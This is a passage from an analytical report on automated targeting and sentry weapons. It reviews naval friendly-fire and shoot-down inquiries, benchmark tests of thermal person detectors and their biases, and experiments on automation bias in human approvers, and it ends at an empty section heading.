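In February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi missile flew towards the American battleship USS Missouri. The Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of metal strips that confuses a missile's radar. The Phalanx gun on a nearby American frigate, USS Jarrett, was in automatic mode. It locked onto the chaff and fired a burst, and four rounds hit the Missouri, 2 or 3 miles away. A Pentagon report on depleted uranium, the metal in the gun's bullets, recounts the incident briefly and says nobody was injured.

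Both ships' defences worked as designed. The Missouri's chaff looked like a target on radar, so the Jarrett's gun fired at it. Whoever left the gun in automatic mode near a friendly ship needed to foresee this risk, because there was hardly time to intervene once the gun had locked on.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had Aegis, a system that combines radar, displays and missile control. The aircraft was an Airbus climbing on a scheduled flight to Dubai, but the crew believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them.

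Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, which the US Department of Defense published as *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). His team compared the ship's data tapes with what the crew remembered.

| Distance from the ship | Altitude on the tapes | What crew members recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 37 km | About 10,000 feet, climbing | One recalled it descending; another recalled 9,000 feet |
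| 28 km | About 11,000 feet, climbing | One recalled 11,000 feet; another recalled 7,700 |
| 19 km, at launch | 12,950 feet, climbing | One recalled 7,800 feet; another recalled 10,000 and falling |

The mistake began when one operator's IFF readout briefly showed a Mode II code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. Military aircraft can answer in Mode II, while airliners use Mode III, the only mode the Airbus sent. The operator had selected the Airbus as it took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the military also used. The symbol on his screen moved with the aircraft, but for almost 90 seconds the readout kept interrogating the area around the airport, where it probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The operator attributed the code to the Airbus, although Aegis never linked the two.

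The petty officer who did most to spread the report that the aircraft was descending had the correct altitude on his own console. Navy medical staff suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that once he was convinced an F-14 was attacking, he unconsciously made the data fit. Fogarty also considered a simpler explanation, that he may have read out the distance, which was falling, and his listeners took it for altitude. One man recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet, but Fogarty matched that figure to a reading taken 33 seconds after the missile struck, when the airliner was falling into the sea.

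*Meaning-less Human Control* gives another explanation. Aegis first labelled the Airbus track 4474, then changed the number to 4131, and the old number went to an American aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Anyone who then looked up 4474 would have read the wrong aircraft's altitude. Fogarty did not adopt this explanation, and he ruled out a related one in which two aircraft shared a number on the data link at the same time. But his timeline shows an operator looking up 4474 a minute or two before the launch, when that aircraft was flying at 448 knots. The ship later reported the supposed F-14's speed as 445 knots, while the tapes show the Airbus at about 380. The similar speeds suggest a mix-up, but track 4474 was at 11,900 feet at that moment, far from 7,800. If the numbers were mixed up, the software's relabelling was partly the cause.

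The large screens in front of Captain Rogers could not show altitude as it changed, so he relied on what people told him. They also drew the air route as a single line, although it was 20 miles wide. The Airbus was about 3 miles from the centre, well inside the route, but Rogers treated its position as a reason to suspect it.

The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, and for most of that time he was fighting Iranian gunboats. One officer jumped up and said the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge it. The officer who advised him on air threats trusted the men reporting the aircraft's altitude, so he did not check it on the console in front of him.

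Another American ship, USS Sides, was tracking the same aircraft. Its captain judged that the aircraft was no threat, partly because it would not pass close to his ship, which made his decision easier. Two of his crew recalled identifying it as a civilian flight.

Fogarty concluded that the captain of the Vincennes might not have fired if he had relied only on the data from his combat system. The recorded data were right, but the crew believed each other instead. This was almost the reverse of the Tornado case, in which the crew in Kuwait believed software that was wrong. Human control does not guarantee better judgement if the human has worse information than the machine.

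This does not mean that Aegis should have made the decision. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his review that the makers of Aegis had never claimed it could identify a type of aircraft. The crew had classed the Airbus as "unknown, assumed enemy" almost as soon as it took off. It then flew towards the ship, and its pilot did not answer warnings he probably never heard. A program set to fire on those grounds would have shot the Airbus down even with an accurate altitude reading.

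Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the last report of a descent may have been decisive, and sent the captain's adviser a letter of censure. Crowe thought the report was probably not decisive and blamed Iran more than anyone else. The defence secretary withdrew the letter. All of these men belonged to the organisation whose ship had fired. Soon after the shooting, Crowe had also wrongly told the public that the airliner was diving and outside its normal route. Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Fogarty's data contradicted both claims. Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the Pentagon planned to change the displays and give operators psychological tests, but disciplined nobody.

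### USS Gettysburg

Thirty-six years later another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, fired at two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea. Shortly before 2 a.m. on 22 December 2024, both jets were coming in to land on the carrier Harry S. Truman after Houthi forces in Yemen had launched drones and cruise missiles at the American ships. The cruiser's crew mistook the jets for cruise missiles. The two people in one jet ejected before a missile hit it, and both survived. A second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

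According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the navy's 152-page investigation describes rushed training and failed equipment. The ship's IFF had failed intermittently, sometimes showing out-of-date information or failing to match its replies with other tracking data. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had also dropped out repeatedly. The people on watch did not know the IFF was not working. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* adds that they relied on displays that were less accurate than they assumed. A clear warning that the IFF was down might have helped them more than the display did, because they could have treated a missing reply as a fault rather than a sign of an enemy.

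The crew also had little to check the display against. The War Zone reports that the cruiser had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and that the radar on a surveillance aircraft overhead was also having trouble. The crew either did not hear or ignored calls for a ceasefire. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the rest of its group. In a statement quoted by Janes, the navy blamed a lack of training together, weak "forceful backup" (subordinates speaking up when they think a decision is wrong) on the cruiser, and poor cohesion across the group.

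The captain decided to shoot, and none of the published findings describes Aegis as firing by itself. Investigators called his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Task & Purpose. Software had contributed by giving him a poor picture of who was in the air. Navy officials later said that the IFF fault affected ships across the fleet, and that the navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis since the shooting. The captain lost his command just over a month after the shooting. Although nobody died in it, the navy was much harder on him than it had been on the captain of the Vincennes.

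### Which causes carry over to sentries

Most of these accidents had more than one cause, and the official findings do not always agree with later analysis.

| Cause | Accidents in which it appears |
|---|---|
| Mechanical fault | Lohatla |
| Misclassification by the machine | Tornado; F/A-18 in Iraq, where the track was false; Phalanx |
| Misleading display or readout | Vincennes; Gettysburg |
| Crew error | Vincennes; Gettysburg; F/A-18 in Iraq, according to the army's board but not Hawley |
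| Poor coordination | Tornado; F/A-18 in Iraq; Gettysburg; probably Phalanx |

*Meaning-less Human Control* argues that investigators blame "human error" because blaming a person is more comfortable than questioning the automation. The F/A-18 case in Iraq supports this, since the army proposed to reprimand an officer for an order that his own system turned into a launch. The other cases fit this explanation less well. The American inquiry into the Tornado identified a faulty transponder and cleared the crew, and the Vincennes inquiry praised Aegis and also cleared the people. Investigators seem at least as reluctant to blame their own side's crews as its machines.

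Poor coordination may be the easiest cause of sentry gun accidents to overlook. The owner's patrols and repair crews walk in front of the gun, as do people who live nearby, and the operator's screen may never show their movements. An army could reduce this risk with procedures and radios, without improving the recognition software, but these would not protect a stranger who has no radio. Broken parts are a separate cause, and can disable a gun when it is needed, as at guard post 250, or make it move when it should be still.

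Misclassification is probably a greater danger for a sentry than for Patriot. British investigators faulted the rule that led Patriot to classify a Tornado jet as a missile, and engineers can tighten such a rule because jets and missiles fly differently. They cannot do the same for a sentry that must distinguish a farmer from a fighter on foot, because the two move alike.

### Kargu-2 in Libya

One incident that people often cite as the first attack by an autonomous weapon has had no accident inquiry. In March 2021, a United Nations panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo on Libya described fighting there a year earlier. It wrote that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers and supply convoys. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish drone that carries an explosive charge and destroys itself when it attacks.

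The panel added that these weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to the operator. This described what the weapons could do. The panel did not identify an attack in which a Kargu-2 had selected its own target, or report that one had killed anybody. Its phrase "remotely engaged" could even suggest that an operator was in control. Many news reports nevertheless concluded that a drone had chosen and killed a person by itself. The manufacturer, which has a commercial interest in the matter, has since said that the drone can't attack unless an operator orders it to.

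An autonomous attack in Libya is therefore possible but unproven. To settle the question, investigators would need the kind of evidence Fogarty had, such as a recording of the drone's settings and commands during a specific attack, matched to a known casualty. A drone that explodes on impact may destroy much of that evidence, and its user has little reason to publish the rest.

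## Tests of automated target recognition

Operating records and accident inquiries rarely show how often recognition software detects people in the camera's view. Researchers publish such figures, but mostly for software meant for cars, drones and security cameras. These figures are relevant to armed sentries because the software uses the same kinds of neural network that a sentry gun could use, and often similar thermal cameras. However, the results depend heavily on which images the researchers chose.

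### One detector on four sets of thermal images

YOLO11n is the smallest version of a fast detector that many researchers use. Jirjees, Ikram and colleagues tested it in *LTV-YOLO* (2026) on two public collections of thermal images and on images they recorded from a research vehicle. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026) tested it on aerial images and kept whole recordings out of the training data so that the test scenes would be unfamiliar.

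| Test images | Measure | YOLO11n's result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenThermalPose2: people in varied activities and weather | Average precision | 99.2% |
| LLVIP: dark streets, from surveillance cameras | Average precision | 96.6% |
| Jirjees and colleagues: children and small or distant adults | Average precision | 84.8% |
| HIT-UAV: people from above, in unfamiliar recordings | Share of people found, at 0.14 false alarms per image | 54.5% |

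Average precision combines misses and false alarms across all thresholds. It is 100% when the software gives every real person a higher score than any false alarm. The last row gives the share of people found instead, so it can't be compared directly with the others. The first three rows can be compared with each other, and they show that average precision drops by 12 to 14 points when the people are small.

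In the aerial test, YOLO11n missed nearly half of the people. Many developers use an easier test. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) notes that developers commonly split one dataset at random into training and test images. If the images come from video, almost identical frames can end up in both sets, so the software is tested on scenes it has practically seen before. Jirjees and colleagues split their images into ten groups balanced between children and adults but don't mention keeping images from the same recording in the same group, so their scores may be too high.

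The aerial paper also tested a detector for small onboard computers that needs less than a tenth of YOLO11n's arithmetic. It found only 10.4% of the people and raised slightly more false alarms than YOLO11n. Its quick first step kept 91% of the people as candidates, so the network that checked the candidates rejected most of those people.

Training for the hard cases helps. Jirjees and colleagues built a detector for children and small or distant adults. It scored 91% on them, six points more than the best standard detector, and scored less than a point below YOLO11n on OpenThermalPose2. But to run quickly, it shrinks each image from 640 by 512 pixels to 140 by 112. An adult who is 24 pixels tall, as at 1 kilometre through the 225-millimetre lens in the earlier example, would shrink to about 5 pixels. A gun that shrank its images this way would lose much of the detail that a long lens provides.

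*YOLOatr* (2025) claims up to 99.6% accuracy in recognising targets at up to 5 kilometres in thermal images for tactical use. The paper notes that this accuracy was not compared with the false-alarm rate. The comparison matters because software that is very good at telling known targets apart can still raise frequent alarms over empty ground.

Driving datasets cover part of a sentry's range. According to *Descriptor* (2026), which documents one such dataset, more than 35% of the labelled people in two thermal driving datasets are at most 29 pixels tall. Through the 225-millimetre lens, an adult is 29 pixels tall at about 820 metres and only 12 pixels tall at 2 kilometres. Good results on these datasets therefore don't support the ranges given in sentry gun brochures.

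### Errors per image and errors per hour

Soldiers who rely on a sentry need to know how many false alarms it raises in a night and how many intruders it misses. Almost no published test reports these numbers, and the usual figures are hard to convert into them.

At 25 images a second, YOLO11n's 0.14 false alarms per image would add up to 12,600 an hour if each one triggered a separate alert. But a single hot stone can cause false alarms in thousands of consecutive images, and the operator may see only one alert for all of them. The number of alerts per hour could therefore range from a handful to many thousands.

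Miss rates for single images are also hard to convert into miss rates for whole crossings. A person who takes 20 minutes to cross open ground appears in thousands of images, so a detector that misses half of the people in single images may still find nearly everyone who crosses. But if the cause of a miss persists, such as a coat at the same temperature as the ground, the detector could miss the same person in every image.

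*Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* reports that adding a short memory of previous images to an earlier version of its lightweight detector cut false alarms from 0.20 to 0.11 per image. The memory did not clearly help the detector find more people.

*What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) uses another common measure, the share of detections that are false. That share depends on how many real targets the test images contain, and a quiet border has far fewer than a dataset built to study targets.

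False alarms also depend on the scenery. Jirjees and colleagues list sun-warmed asphalt, engine blocks and reflections from metal as causes of false alarms in thermal images. They report that adding artificial hot spots to their training images reduced false alarms, but they don't say by how much. To find a particular gun's hourly rate of false alarms, its owner would have to leave it watching the actual fence for weeks, in different weather, and count them.

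### Hidden people, darkness and bad weather

A person walking up to a fence may be partly hidden by a wall or a bush. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, measured how much this affects detection. They ran eight detectors on 34,720 street images from 31 European cities, with 194,909 labelled pedestrians, all more than 60 pixels tall. At a threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed 22% of the pedestrians on average. The miss rate was 21 percentage points higher when a lower-body joint, such as a knee or an ankle, was hidden. The difference was 12 points for the upper body and 5 for the head.

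The detectors therefore seem to rely heavily on legs, which is a weakness for a sentry because low walls and tall grass hide the legs first. Their miss rate was also about 7 percentage points higher for people whose legs were straight and close together, usually because they were standing still, than for people in a walking pose. Someone who obeys a loudspeaker's order to halt may become slightly harder for such software to find, though a tracker already following the person might not lose them.

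The choice of detector mattered even more. At the same threshold, Cascade R-CNN missed 6% of people and MGAN 42%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 increased Cascade R-CNN's miss rate to only 11%, but increased that of the newer YOLOv12-S from 20% to 62%. Two guns with the same threshold but different detectors can therefore miss very different shares of people. Khoshkdahan and colleagues compare only misses, so Cascade R-CNN may have missed fewer people partly because it was more prone to false alarms.

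Detectors that use ordinary cameras miss many more people at night. In *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (2023), Li, Sarro and colleagues tested eight detectors on 8,311 street images. According to the paper's later revision, the detectors missed 19% of adults by day and 38% at night. These figures apply only to a sentry's ordinary (day) camera.

There is much less evidence about bad weather. Li and colleagues wanted to compare weather conditions, but their four datasets contained hardly any fog or snow and only 277 images with rain, compared with 3,800 without. Jirjees and colleagues recorded some scenes in falling snow but added artificial fog and rain to their training images, because labelled images of bad weather are scarce. Artificial fog may not reproduce how real fog weakens heat radiation over a kilometre of air.

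Pedestrians in a city also aren't trying to hide. Camouflage would probably raise the miss rate, but none of these street tests measured by how much.

### Children, women and skin colour

Li and colleagues found that all eight detectors missed children more often than adults. The table shows the results for four detectors and the average for all eight.

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Ratio |
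|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 5.0 |
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% | 3.4 |
| MGAN | 33.6% | 46.5% | 1.4 |
| PRNet | 44.7% | 61.3% | 1.4 |
| Average of all eight | 23.8% | 43.9% | 1.8 |

The better detectors missed fewer children than the weaker ones, but their advantage was larger with adults. Faster R-CNN missed one adult in 19 and one child in four. A single accuracy figure for "people" would hide this gap, because adults make up 97% of the people with an age label.

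Brandao's *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) had already concluded that detectors clearly did worse on children. Khoshkdahan and colleagues give its result as 1.3 to 1.4 times as many misses for children as for adults. Li and colleagues' data are larger but still include only 591 children, 68 of them in the dataset recorded entirely at night. They report that the detectors missed 63% of children at night, but with so few children, the figure for any one detector could easily be ten percentage points off.

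Size probably explains much of the gap. Li and colleagues show that children and missed pedestrians both tend to take up less of the image, but they don't compare children with adults who look equally small. If size were the whole explanation, a one-metre-tall child at 500 metres would be about as hard to find as a 1.8-metre adult at 900 metres, and a longer lens would help.

It is unclear whether newer detectors have closed the gap between children and adults. Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested newer models but did not compare age groups. *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (2026) cites reported gains for small objects in the latest YOLO generation, which should help with children, but also cites studies confirming that children remain harder to detect. The 91% that Jirjees and colleagues achieved is encouraging, but it combines children with small or distant adults,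 so it can't show whether the gap has closed. Settling the question would require repeating Li and colleagues' comparison with current detectors and many more children.

Training a detector on images of a particular group may help with other groups too. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions* (2025) reports an average precision of 89.1% for a detector trained on thermal images of such people. This matters for a sentry because someone who can't walk normally may also be unable to run away or lie down when a loudspeaker tells them to.

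The first version of Li and colleagues' paper reported that detectors missed dark-skinned people 7.5 percentage points more often than light-skinned people, and took its title from that finding. In the revised version, *Bias Behind the Wheel*, they missed light-skinned people 0.4 points more often, a difference that isn't statistically significant. Only one of the four datasets had labels for skin tone. Thermal cameras don't record skin colour, so any difference by skin colour would mainly affect a sentry's day camera. The revised version also reports no difference between men and women by day, but at night the detectors missed 37% of women and 33% of men.

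A car may run over a child its software fails to detect. A gun won't aim at an undetected child, but it also can't hold its fire to spare one standing beside the target. Software that does detect a child usually labels the child only as a "person". The system for combating child labour also estimates age, and it detects faces as well as bodies, but at 1 kilometre a face is about two pixels wide through the 225-millimetre lens.

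### A gun or a bag of crisps

Recognising a weapon is harder than finding the person carrying it, because the weapon is much smaller. At 500 metres through the same lens, a 90-centimetre rifle is about 24 pixels long and one or two pixels thick, and so is a shovel handle. At 1 kilometre, both are half that size. A rifle carried outdoors for hours may also be close to the temperature of the ground behind it, which makes it hard to see with a thermal camera.

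The tests of person detection don't measure whether a system can recognise what a person is holding. Khoshkdahan and colleagues' detectors found people with a bent elbow, who were often holding a phone or carrying something, about 5 points more reliably than people with straight arms, but the detectors did not have to recognise the object.

A case at a US school shows how such an error can happen at close range. On 20 October 2025, software from Omnilert flagged Taki Allen's bag of Doritos crisps as a possible gun at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Police pointed guns at Allen, a student there, and handcuffed him. Allen later said he had held the bag with "two hands and one finger out", according to Campus Security Today's *One Incident Shows How AI Still Isn't the Perfect Solution* (2025). The Banner, a Baltimore newspaper, reports that the bag was in his pocket by the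 time the police arrived.

Omnilert's spokesperson blamed the lighting, the colours on the bag and the way Allen was holding it, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Doritos Mistaken for Gun by Baltimore, Maryland High School*. All of these vary constantly in any crowd, so the explanation gives little reason to think the error was a freak event. But we can't calculate an error rate from one case. The system had been running since 2023 on more than 7,000 cameras, and we would need to know how many alerts it had raised and how many real guns it had missed.

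The school district's security staff had checked and cancelled the alert, but the principal did not know this, and the police became involved. Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School* (2025) attributes the handcuffing to miscommunication among administrators. After a review, school officials said staff needed retraining, while county councilman Julian Jones spoke of "multiple failure points", The Banner reported. Better communication could have prevented the confrontation, but not the false alarm.

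A border operator would have less information. School staff could check the picture against a place they knew, and the police could search the student. An operator who sees a long, thin shape in a stranger's hands from a kilometre away can't search the person to find out whether it is a rifle or a walking stick.

### Eight Marines and a cardboard box

In the best-known failure of a person detector, Marines evaded an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box. This happened during Squad X, a DARPA programme that gave infantry squads robots and sensors. DARPA official Phil Root told the story to Paul Scharre, who included it in his book *Four Battlegrounds*. Task & Purpose retold it on 24 January 2023 in *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*.

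For six days, a squad of US Marines walked around in front of the system to provide training data. On the seventh, the engineers challenged them to touch the robot without being detected. Eight Marines tried, and the system detected none of them. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two approached under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him.

The article gives no date for the test. DARPA (2018) described the programme's first experiment in November 2018, and DARPA (2019) described a field test with Marines in July 2019, so the test in the article probably took place around then. Scharre cautioned that the result did not reflect what such systems could do in 2023, and detectors have improved since.

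The story is second-hand, and eight people are a small sample. But if the system had a 50% chance of detecting each Marine, independently of the others, the chance of all eight getting through would be 1 in 256. Some of them moved in pairs, which makes the result less unlikely, but bad luck is still a poor explanation. The system had learned to recognize walking Marines, and these Marines were doing something else, which is an extreme form of distribution shift. The Marines found this weakness in a day.

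Smaller changes in the images can also increase false alarms. In the aerial test, the developers set each detector's threshold to allow 0.1 false alarms per image on one group of recordings. On unfamiliar recordings, the detectors raised 0.14 to 0.20, or 40 to 100% more than intended. All the recordings came from the same collection. A gun may face a bigger change when it moves to another country or when summer turns to winter, and its owner could find this out only by testing it again.

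Colijn and Podar add that the scene can change during a war, for example when an army adopts new uniforms. This applies to target recognition because a network keeps using what it learned until someone retrains it. In their white paper, they argue against relying on these weapons but report no test results. Much of the paper concerns machines that pursue the wrong goal or resist being switched off, which has little to do with a camera that labels people. Bouwmans and colleagues recommend testing detectors across several datasets and in unfamiliar scenes. They also think it is misguided to search for a single best method, because different methods suit different environments.

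An armed sentry has to identify targets on a particular border or front line, but few published tests use military images, and armies usually classify their own trials. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the software on a given gun would do better or worse than YOLO11n did in the aerial test.

People can also mislead a detector deliberately. Researchers have designed patterns that look harmless to a person but change a neural network's output. Li and colleagues mention one project that generated billboards meant to make self-driving cars steer wrongly. Success against one network in an experiment means that high accuracy on ordinary images doesn't guarantee accuracy against an opponent who has studied the system. It doesn't establish how often such an attack would work against a gun, which may have different software and a different camera and may be much further away. Scharre points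 out that armies always face people who adapt. An army that tests its guns only on volunteers walking normally past the camera won't learn how the software copes with someone trying to fool it.

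## Experiments on people who supervise or approve the shot

An operator who must approve each shot is supposed to reject the detector's false alarms, as well as correct detections of people it would be unlawful to shoot. Approval can't correct the detector's misses, because the operator gets no alert to check. Psychologists who study automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, separate these cases. Acting on a wrong recommendation is an error of commission, and doing nothing because no alarm sounded is an error of omission. The main experiments with military targets measure only errors of commission.

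### Advice from a robot that was guessing

Holbrook and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran a simulated drone mission with 135 students in a laboratory and then with 423 people online. The researchers first showed participants pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike so that they would take the task seriously. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for about two-thirds of a second each, marked with a tick for enemies or a tilde (~) for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, participants answered again, and then they chose whether to fire a missile.

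The robot did not analyse the photographs. It agreed with half of the answers and disagreed with the other half, whether or not they were right.

| When the robot disagreed | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants changed their identification | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Participants went against their first identification when deciding whether to fire | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy of first answers, all rounds | 72.1% | 65.0% |
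| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

After the robot objected, the online participants were right less than half the time, which is worse than chance. When a person is right two times in three, a robot that objects at random is usually wrong to object. The robot objected in only half the rounds, and almost nobody changed an answer after it agreed, so the loss of accuracy across all rounds was about half the loss shown in the table.

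The robot's appearance made little difference. In the online version, people deferred to a talking humanoid in 67.9% of disagreements and to a plain machine that displayed its verdict as text in 65.1%. The second figure is more relevant to a sentry gun, whose operator sees a label on a screen.

Participants' uncertainty mattered much more. In both versions, those who kept their answer had been about 66% confident in it, while those who changed it had been about 50% confident. Participants were also less willing to change from "civilians" to "enemies" than from "enemies" to "civilians", which suggests that people resist bad advice to fire somewhat more than bad advice to hold fire.

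Holbrook and colleagues concede that their task does not resemble the way armies identify threats. It was a memory test, and an operator who can keep watching a live picture has more information than someone trying to remember a tick. But the operator may be just as unsure when the figure on the screen is only 12 pixels tall.

### Nine countries and a little knowledge of AI

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and South Korea. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to say whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. An adviser then gave its opinion, and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had finished its testing, and whether its advice was correct.

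People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. This figure includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with them, so it isn't directly comparable with the much higher figure from the drone experiment. If the adviser disagreed about half the time and people rarely switched after agreement, they switched in nearly half of the rounds with disagreement.

How often people switched after AI advice also varied with what they knew about AI. Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index. People at the bottom of the index switched about 20% of the time, those in the middle 25%, and those at the top 16%. Horowitz and Kahn's explanation is that people who know nothing about AI distrust it, people who know a little overrate it, and people who know a lot can judge when to rely on it. The figure for the top of the index is uncertain, because only 25 of the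 9,016 participants answered both quiz questions on AI correctly. The figures also compare different people, so they do not show that teaching someone about AI would change how often that person switches.

Changing an answer was sometimes reasonable. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing, and someone who can't do the task has good reason to listen to an adviser who supposedly can. People who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

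### Future officers

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the AI's advice was wrong in an easier round, cadets had about an 8% chance of switching to the wrong answer, compared with about 18% for the others, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI. The paper's main figures are lower, at 3.9% and 9.0%, because they are shares of all easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was correct.

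The cadets may have done better for several reasons. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the comparison group got 52%, and they took the survey three years after that group, when AI was more familiar. Kahn and colleagues think the academy's training helped but say they can't prove it.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would mean that people trust AI too little far more often than too much. This figure is doubtful because the analysis is described as covering trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and four in nine of those rounds came with AI advice, which would give about 524 rounds with advice. The paper counts 516, although random advice should have agreed with the cadets about half the time.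 A cadet who kept a correct answer after the AI confirmed it may therefore have been counted as rejecting good advice.

Cadets also take advice on questions with no correct answer. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) gave 62 American military cadets either a robot or a human adviser for three months of command exercises. The cadets then had to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. Their adviser first recommended the option with the fewest deaths overall, which meant sacrificing all the civilians. Twenty of the 41 cadets with a robot adviser moved towards that option, as did 10 of the 21 with a human one. When the adviser then recommended the opposite, 28 of those 30 changed their answer again.

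No group answered a second time without advice, so some cadets might have changed their answers anyway, or because they guessed what the researchers wanted. The groups were also small. Still, nothing in the results suggests that the cadets learned from three months of working with a robot to give its advice less weight than a person's.

### Long watches, frequent alarms and short deadlines

*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a National Academies book on armoured vehicle crews, reports that people are not well suited to watching for rare events, particularly after disrupted sleep. On a simulated three-hour sentry watch, soldiers grew slower to detect targets and were significantly more restless within the first hour. A periodic touch signal reduced the slowing, but a faint smell did not.

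An automatic detector should help here, because the operator no longer has to search the picture for hours. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* tested this with undersea threats. Automatic cues did not improve people's detection or classification when they were alert, but their detection with the cues did not get worse when they were tired. However, tired participants became more confident in their own false alarms. A tired operator who also has to approve shots may therefore be less likely to take a second look when it is most needed.

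Frequent false alarms create a different problem, because an operator who has dismissed 50 deer will probably look less carefully at the next alert, which may be a person. There is little direct evidence on how quickly this happens to people guarding a border. In the undersea experiment, trust in the cues fell over time, but this cannot be attributed to false alarms because the researchers could not separate the effects of fatigue from those of using the system. The drone experiment suggests the opposite, since people deferred to a robot whose advice was random. However, they could check its advice only against their own memory, whereas a deer at a fence usually comes close enough for the operator to recognise it.

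Operators can trust software too much even when it is very accurate, and those who have never seen the gun make a mistake have little practice in catching one. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found significantly more automation bias when software was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

In the harder rounds of the aircraft experiment, participants had less time and saw less of the aircraft. Compared with the easier rounds, they changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often after AI advice and about 4 points more often after human advice. Because the researchers changed the time and the picture together, it is unclear how much of the increase came from time pressure. A border operator usually has longer than these participants did, unless the army's procedure sets a short deadline for approval.

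### Remedies

The evidence for training is the most encouraging, but the West Point comparison can't separate the effect of training from the cadets' other advantages. Practice in interpreting the image may be as important as lessons about AI. *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, a review of 15 eye-tracking studies, found that officers who decide correctly whether to shoot direct their attention quickly and precisely. In one study, elite officers who correctly shot armed suspects increased their focus on the object in the suspect's hand from 18% to 71%. A border operator could learn the same habit, but it would help little when a distant rifle is barely visible on the screen.

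Researchers have tested only crude warnings about uncertainty. In the aircraft experiments, they told participants that the adviser had either completed extensive testing or was still being tested. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for the "well-tested" adviser, while the comparison group hardly distinguished between the two. The advice was correct or incorrect at random, so the "well-tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but the cadets were responding to a claim about testing. An army whose soldiers do this needs to be sure that its supplier's claims are true.

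A general warning seems to have even less effect, since the robot in the drone experiment had told participants that it could make mistakes. Neither experiment showed people a separate confidence score for each target. A sentry gun's software could show one, which might help if the score were reliable.

In both experiments, participants gave their own judgement before seeing the machine's, and many still abandoned their own. Neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the machine's answer first, so this order may still have made people less likely to defer to the machine. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the AI's advice, or showing the advice only on request. Their evidence is that similar measures reduced overtrust in AI among people planning healthy meals, a very different task from deciding whether to shoot.

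This order is hard to arrange with a sentry gun because its alarm is already a suggestion. The software could report only that something is moving and hide its label until the operator has classified the figure. That would not suit a turret such as Bullfrog, which identifies and tracks the target before the operator decides whether to approve the shot. Even if the label is hidden, the operator's first judgement may not be independent of the software. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* found that people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after they stopped receiving its help. An operator who has spent months with a detector that labels every crouching figure a threat might start to see them as threats too.

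None of these experiments tested a second approver. A second person who hears the first one's verdict may go along with it, as happened on the Vincennes. Horowitz and Kahn's participants also followed human advisers, in some conditions more readily than AI ones. A second approver would probably help most by judging the target before hearing the first verdict, and from a different camera if possible, because two people who look at the same blurred figure are likely to make the same mistake.

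### Mistakes people make without a machine

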